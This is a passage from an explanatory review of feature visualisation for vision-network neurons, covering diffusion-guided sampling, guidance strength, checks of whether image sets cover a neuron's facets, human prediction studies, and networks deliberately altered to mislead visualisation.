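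The content of the images can also depend on the level of activation. For one feature, samples with lower activation showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. Samples with higher activation consistently showed a tennis ball, in more varied surroundings. Someone who looked only at the images with the highest activation would describe the feature as a ball detector. Zhou and colleagues chose this single example as an illustration, but checking several levels takes little more work than producing all the images at one level.

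On an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. It needs about twice as much memory as MACO. Generating 30 images with EnergyDPS takes 48 minutes for one feature and would take about 33 days for 1,000 features. Zhou's group report that finding the top photographs by scanning ImageNet takes 4,252 seconds, but a single scan can record the activations of all features at once, so the time per feature is small.

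### Neurons in the macaque brain

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, had already guided a diffusion model with networks that predict the responses of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual cortex. They produced images for individual neurons with one network and tested them on another with a different architecture. These images transferred better to the second network than those from gradient ascent, and took 4.7 times less computation to produce.

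This suggests that a diffusion prior suppresses patterns that exploit the quirks of one predictive network. That helps neuroscientists, because the quirks belong to the model rather than the brain, but someone studying an artificial network may want to know about them.

### When the variety comes from the prior

The main risk of all these methods is that a reader takes variety supplied by the prior for variety in the neuron. Suppose that an image consists of two independent parts, an object u and a background v, and that the neuron responds only to u. Then

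q_β(u, v) = p(u) exp(βs(u)) p(v) / Z.

The backgrounds follow p(v) exactly, as if there were no neuron. A set of samples might show the same round object on a beach, in a kitchen and on a lawn. Such samples show that the neuron responds to the object against different backgrounds, but not that it has separate facets for beaches, kitchens and lawns.

Some objects and backgrounds tend to appear together in photographs, which makes the problem worse. Sampling for a neuron that responds only to tennis balls will produce many images with tennis courts, because the diffusion model has learned that the two occur together. Gradient ascent from noise has no diffusion model to introduce a court this way. An image from a generative model is therefore weaker evidence that the neuron responds to any particular part of it, unless the researcher removes that part and measures the activation again.

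Zhou and colleagues guided the same sampler with both a feature and a text description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the match with the description rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed markedly. They use this result to argue against adding outside objectives such as prompts, but the diffusion prior is also an outside influence, although a less specific one.

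Replacing the prior with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 images of faces lowered one automatic measure of image quality from 0.58 to 0.48 but hardly changed another, which went from 6.78 to 6.74. A good quality score therefore doesn't show that the prior suits the feature. Generating images without guidance, or for unrelated neurons, is a more direct check.

A prior can also keep sampling from finding inputs that the neuron responds to. Suppose the diffusion model assigns a noise pattern a probability e¹⁰⁰⁰ times lower than a photograph's, and the pattern's activation is higher by 10. The pattern becomes as likely as the photograph only at β = 100, so it never appears at ordinary values of β. Nguyen's group had a milder form of this problem when generating images from captions. Results were poor for "people" and "giraffe", which were not categories in the generator's training data,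 though the generator did produce convincing hotel rooms and alleys without having trained on those classes.

Leaving out noise patterns is reasonable when the set is meant to describe how a neuron behaves on ordinary photographs. But it is a serious omission when the goal is to find inputs that could fool the network, and in that case gradient ascent with a weak prior should accompany the sampling.

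### Choosing the guidance strength

The guidance strength determines which facets appear. Suppose a neuron doesn't respond to 97% of natural images, but has an activation of 8 on the 2% that show one facet and 10 on the 1% that show another. The table shows what exact sampling from q_β would give.

| β | Images with no activation | Facet with activation 8 | Facet with activation 10 | Average activation |
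|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 12% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 31% | 42% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 21% | 78% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 9.9 |

With too little guidance, most images are unrelated to the neuron. They have low activations and look like the diffusion model's unguided output. Too much guidance makes the weaker facet disappear. This loss is hard to detect from the average activation, which rises only from 9.5 to 9.9 between β = 1 and β = 2, while the weaker facet's share drops from 21% to 4%. Near-identical images, or activations far above those of any photograph, are clearer signs of excessive guidance.

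In this example, moderate guidance works well when combined with a minimum activation for each image. At β = 0.5, discarding the images with no activation leaves both facets well represented, and getting 30 usable images takes about 41 samples. At β = 0.25, it would take about 138 samples. At 96 seconds per sample, that is nearly four hours instead of just over one.

The right β, like the temperature in Langevin sampling, depends on the scale of the activation, so it is easier to choose a target activation and search for the β that reaches it. With exact sampling, this search is simple because the average activation never falls as β rises. Its slope with respect to β equals the variance of the activation among the samples, which can't be negative.

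Zhou's group used the activation of the top four photographs as the target, which suits a comparison between methods but favours the strongest facet. For a heart-shaped feature, they also measured how far the guided images moved from the diffusion model's ordinary output. Two unguided sets were 0.3 apart, while the distance for guided images was 30 at an average activation of 6, 49 at 10 and 65 at 16. These distances don't identify a correct activation level, so a set meant to cover a neuron's facets should include images from several levels, each labelled with its activation.

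## Checking whether the images represent what the neuron responds to

The variety in a set of images may come from the prior or the search instead of the neuron, and even a set that shows real facets may leave others out. Five checks reveal many of these problems. The activation floor comes first because an image that doesn't activate the neuron is no evidence of what the neuron responds to.

### The checks in order

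To check the images, researchers can run each finished image through the unmodified network, without the penalty and random transformations used to generate it, and compare its activation with a minimum set in advance. A minimum based on photographs, such as the activation that only the top 0.1% of a large collection reach, is easier to justify than a percentage of the best synthetic image's activation. A set passes if nearly all its images reach the minimum. If many fail, the prior or the diversity term probably has too much weight, or the guidance is too weak. Any count should include only the images that reach the minimum.

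The exact floor can affect the result. In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhou and colleagues raised the target activation by 0.08 and measured how far the distribution moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest level they tried, the distribution with a sharp cut-off moved by 0.035 and their smoother one moved by 0.019. The later counts are therefore worth repeating with a slightly higher and a slightly lower floor.

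The next step is to group the remaining images twice, using two unrelated distance measures. One could compare the contributions of the units in the layer below, and the other could use features from a separate network such as CLIP. Neither should be the measure that the search maximised, because the search will have pushed the images apart on that measure. A set passes if the two groupings largely agree. If six groups under one measure merge into two under the other, only the division into two has support from both.

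The prior-only control uses the same sampler with the neuron's influence set to zero, which for EnergyDPS means β = 0. If few control images fall into the groups or reach the floor, the neuron probably accounts for the groups. But if 40% of the guided images show a beach and 40% of the control images do too, the beaches aren't evidence of what the neuron responds to. Gradient ascent with a simple penalty needs a different control, because without the neuron it moves towards the image with the lowest penalty, which is often plain grey. Images generated for several unrelated neurons are a more informative control.

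The random-weight control repeats the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. It needs a new floor because the activations will be on a different scale. Unlike the prior-only control, it gives the sampler a gradient from a network, but one that training has not shaped. The set passes if the random network gives fewer groups or groups with different content, as the comparison by Cadena and colleagues suggests it should. If the same groups appear, they probably come from the architecture or the sampler. A stricter version randomises only the neuron's own incoming weights and keeps the trained layers below. If the images are still as varied, the variety probably comes from those layers.

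None of these controls can reveal a facet that the sampler never reached. That takes a search through held-out photographs, which played no part in making the set or in choosing the floor and the distance cut-off:

1. Select the held-out photographs whose activation is above the floor.
2. Crop each one to the part that activates the neuron, so that two pictures don't match merely because of their backgrounds.
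3. Measure the distance from each crop to the nearest image in the set, and count the photograph as unmatched if this exceeds the cut-off.
4. Look at the unmatched photographs and sort them into kinds.

A set of synthetic images passes if few photographs are unmatched and no group of those photographs, even a small one, forms a recognisable kind of input. Synthetic images often differ from photographs in texture, so the distance can be large even when both show the same thing. The researcher should therefore calibrate the cut-off on pairs of synthetic images and photographs that people have judged to be alike or different. The search can also find a group of synthetic images that no photograph matches. These may be artefacts, or they may show a kind of input missing from the photograph collection.

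### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher samples 20 images for a neuron, and 17 are above the floor. Both distance measures divide these 17 into the same six groups, of 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 images. The researcher then draws 200 photographs at random from the held-out ones above the floor, and 30 match nothing in the set.

If neither control showed a problem, at least six visibly different kinds of image activate the neuron strongly. Two groups have only one member, so by the Good-Turing estimate, about 2/17 = 12% of further images above the floor would belong to new groups. This estimate applies only to this sampler with these settings and doesn't include facets the sampler cannot reach.

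The set matches 170 of the 200 photographs (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 89%). The researcher should compare the 170 with the number that the prior-only images match. If 17 prior-only images match 50 of the same photographs, then images can match a quarter of the photographs without any influence from the neuron.

The 85% is a share of photographs, whereas coverage is a share of the kinds of input. To estimate coverage, the researcher has to know what the 30 unmatched photographs show. The table assumes that each of the six groups matches at least one photograph.

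| What the 30 unmatched photographs show | Kinds found in total | Kinds that the set represents |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds already in the set, which the distance measure failed to match | 6 | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| One new kind | 7 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Three new kinds, ten photographs each | 9 | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Ten new kinds, three photographs each | 16 | 6 of 16 (38%) |

These percentages include only the kinds that the researcher found. If a kind makes up 1% of the strongly activating photographs, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 shows it. Kinds that are missing from the collection, or whose activations fall just below the floor, never appear.

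The researcher can report that the set shows six kinds of input and matches 85% of the strongly activating photographs in a named collection, at a stated floor and cut-off. The report should also describe the kinds of photograph that the set does not match. These results do not show that the neuron has six facets, or that the set covers 85% of what the neuron responds to.

### Telling facets from unrelated concepts

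The six groups could be facets of one concept, or the neuron could be polysemantic. The names of the objects in the images are a poor guide to which is true. For example, *SALVE* describes a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to both churches and petrol pumps. The photographs that activate it most contain tower-like structures, so the feature may be responding to that shape in both.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether one visual feature explains a set of images that activate a neuron, with heatmaps marking where the neuron fires. The instructions allow the objects to differ if the neuron consistently responds to the same stripes, curves or glossy surfaces. A model asked for a common feature may find one in almost any collection, so a useful control is to show it a mix of images from two unrelated neurons.

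The researcher can test a proposed common feature by experiment. For the tower feature, they could make pictures of a plain column without a church or a pump, and find photographs of churches without towers. If the column activates the feature strongly and the churches without towers don't, the shape is a good explanation. If those churches activate it too, something else about churches must matter.

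A sparse autoencoder can show whether a neuron mixes several features. It approximates the activation of neuron k as

aₖ ≈ bₖ + Σⱼ fⱼDₖⱼ,

where fⱼ is the activation of feature j, Dₖⱼ is the neuron's entry in that feature's direction, and bₖ is a constant. The products fⱼDₖⱼ show how much each feature adds to the neuron's activation for a given image. If one image gives fⱼ = 5 for a feature with Dₖⱼ = 2, and another image gives fⱼ = 4 for a different feature with Dₖⱼ = 2.5, both features add 10, and the neuron's activation doesn't distinguish the two images.

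Suppose one feature accounts for most of the activation in four of the groups in the invented example, and another feature for most of it in the other two. The set then looks varied partly because the neuron mixes two features, one with four facets and the other with two. Visualising each feature separately would remove the mixing but keep the facets, so the five checks are still necessary.

The number of features also depends on the autoencoder, since a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. Before interpreting the products, the researcher should check that their sum is close to the neuron's real activation.

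### Whether the images help people predict activations

Another way to judge visualisations is to test whether people who have seen them can predict what else activates the neuron. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this for channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

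In the first experiment, ten people familiar with such networks judged 45 channels. For each channel, they saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. In the second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them without such expertise, judged 80 channels. With a single strongly activating image as the reference, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

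In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part. Each square had the average colour of the pixels it covered. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The study compared five kinds of reference images, with 50 online participants for each.

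Accuracy was 60% without reference images and 67% with synthetic ones. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images gave 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible, which requires no reference images, would have given 63%. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but there was no sign that they showed the cause of an activation better than photographs.

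Borowski's group added a diversity term whenever they showed more than one synthetic image, and the 2021 study used nine images optimised for diversity with the same method. Neither study included nine images made without the diversity term, so the rise in accuracy from one image to nine could be due to the number of images, their diversity, or both.

People can also do well on these tasks when the set of images is missing a facet. If that facet appears in 5% of the test photographs and people guess on those, their overall accuracy drops by at most 2.5 percentage points. A test of coverage would have to deliberately include rare kinds of input and report accuracy for each kind.

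### Later studies with people

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) repeated the task with covered photographs to evaluate MACO. Participants saw four synthetic images at a time, for 19 classes and three networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 174 participants predicted activations better with MACO than with the older method from *Feature Visualization*, and that the vision transformer was harder to interpret than the two convolutional networks. The study did not compare diverse sets of images with uniform ones.

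*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended the original task to more networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) later found a problem with the task in an experiment on two of the same networks. The experiment replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry little information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32. People could still rule out the wrong answer by comparing it with the weakly activating references.

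Earlier scores from this design, including the 82% for synthetic images, may therefore be partly due to elimination. Accounting for this can reverse a comparison. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer exceeded its baseline by about 26 points and ResNet-50 by about 23.

Colin and colleagues showed people one MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps for a sparse autoencoder feature. Instead of choosing between a right and a wrong answer, people either clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The analysis included 377 participants and six vision transformers. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score for clicking was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, but only 71 to 80 for the four newer general-purpose models. Participants saw the MACO image and the photographs together,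 so the study can't show what the MACO image added.

People were slightly more confident when describing DINOv2's features than any other model's, yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking. This is a reason to be cautious about clarity ratings such as those for EnergyDPS, since people can find a feature clear and still misunderstand it.

### Scores that don't measure coverage

As of October 2026, no benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to score sets of visualisations for coverage. Görgün and colleagues evaluate images for hidden neurons by subtracting the neuron's average activation on control images from its average on the synthetic images. They also use AUC, which measures how selectively the neuron responds to the synthetic images. Neither measures coverage, since twenty copies of one good image could score well on both.

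The term "neuron coverage" has a different meaning in software testing. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) defines it as the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold. It counts neurons, not the kinds of input that activate one neuron. A related measure divides the activation range into k equal parts and counts how many the inputs reach. This could show whether a set includes several levels of activation, but it would count two facets with the same activation as one.

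A researcher can test a method on a unit with known facets before using it on an unknown neuron. For example, they could build a unit whose activation is the highest of three class neurons' activations, after scaling them to the same range. If ten runs produced images of only one class, the method would have missed the other two.

### Networks altered to mislead visualisation

Geirhos's group showed that visualisations can be entirely wrong about how a neuron responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut under feature visualisation. It combines a feather unit F, a doughnut unit D and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones. The circuit amounts to

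A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large constant. With k = 100, D = 8 and F = 5, a natural image gives A = 0 + 5 and a synthetic one gives A = 8 + 0. Gradient ascent starts from noise, which the classifier recognises as unnatural, so the search only ever maximises D.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the last-layer units of InceptionV1 in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second attack, on ResNet-50, they gave each unit an extra part that stays at zero for natural images and switches on only at the much higher activations that feature visualisation usually reaches. Feature visualisation then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in a layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

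The first attack can work on sampled sets whenever the classifier can recognise the sampler's images. A classifier trained on images from gradient ascent might label a diffusion model's images as photographs, but an attacker who knew the sampler could train the classifier on its output. The second attack is less likely to work if the sampler produces natural images whose activations stay within the range of photographs. Images with activations far above that range therefore need closer inspection.

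The held-out search would expose the doughnut picture, because the photographs that strongly activate A all show feathers and match nothing in the set. But the search does not protect against every attack. Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have manipulated which photographs activate a unit most.

### Different paths through an unaltered network

Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. In every layer, they compared the activations caused by images synthesised for class neurons with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means a synthetic image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another, and 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of different classes are to one another.

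The synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

This conclusion may be slightly too strong. Photographs of one class often share backgrounds as well as objects, which makes them more similar to one another. A synthetic image that correctly shows only the object would lack the background and so score lower. But shared backgrounds alone probably don't explain scores near 0 in layers that detect parts of objects.

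The same comparison works for a sampled set. A hidden neuron has no class, so the researcher can compare each group of images with the held-out photographs that match that group. Images from a diffusion model would probably score higher than those from gradient ascent because they resemble photographs more closely. But Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the test doesn't prove that a visualisation is trustworthy. An unguided image of the same object might also score just as high.

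### What the highest activation reveals about a neuron

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that we can infer little about how a neuron responds to other images from the images with the highest and lowest activation. For example, if images have two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, one neuron could have activation 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But the image (1, 0) gives the first neuron an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

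The general theorem covers several families of functions, including neural networks. It concerns rules that predict a neuron's activation for new images from its highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. For any such rule, each family contains a neuron for which the rule's worst error is at least half the range between those two activations. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than half the range. Reliable predictions are possible for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input. If a function is known to change slowly enough, it is also possible to predict whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

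The theorem doesn't directly cover a sampled set, which contains more images, each with its own activation. In the two-pixel example, a single extra image at (1, 0) tells the neurons apart. But a real neuron is far more complicated, and if nothing limits how fast its activation can change, knowing its activation for 20 images doesn't constrain its activation for any other image. If the activation can change by at most L per unit of distance, then an image at distance d from a sampled one has an activation within Ld of the sampled image's activation. This bound is useful only for images very close to a sampled one, and most photographs aren't that close.

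Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining it with other evidence such as photographs. The held-out search adds that evidence, and it supports a weaker claim than the one the theorem rules out. The theorem is about the worst error over all possible images, whereas 170 matches out of 200 is an estimate for one collection of photographs. A random sample is enough for that estimate, but the estimate doesn't carry over to a different collection, such as medical scans.
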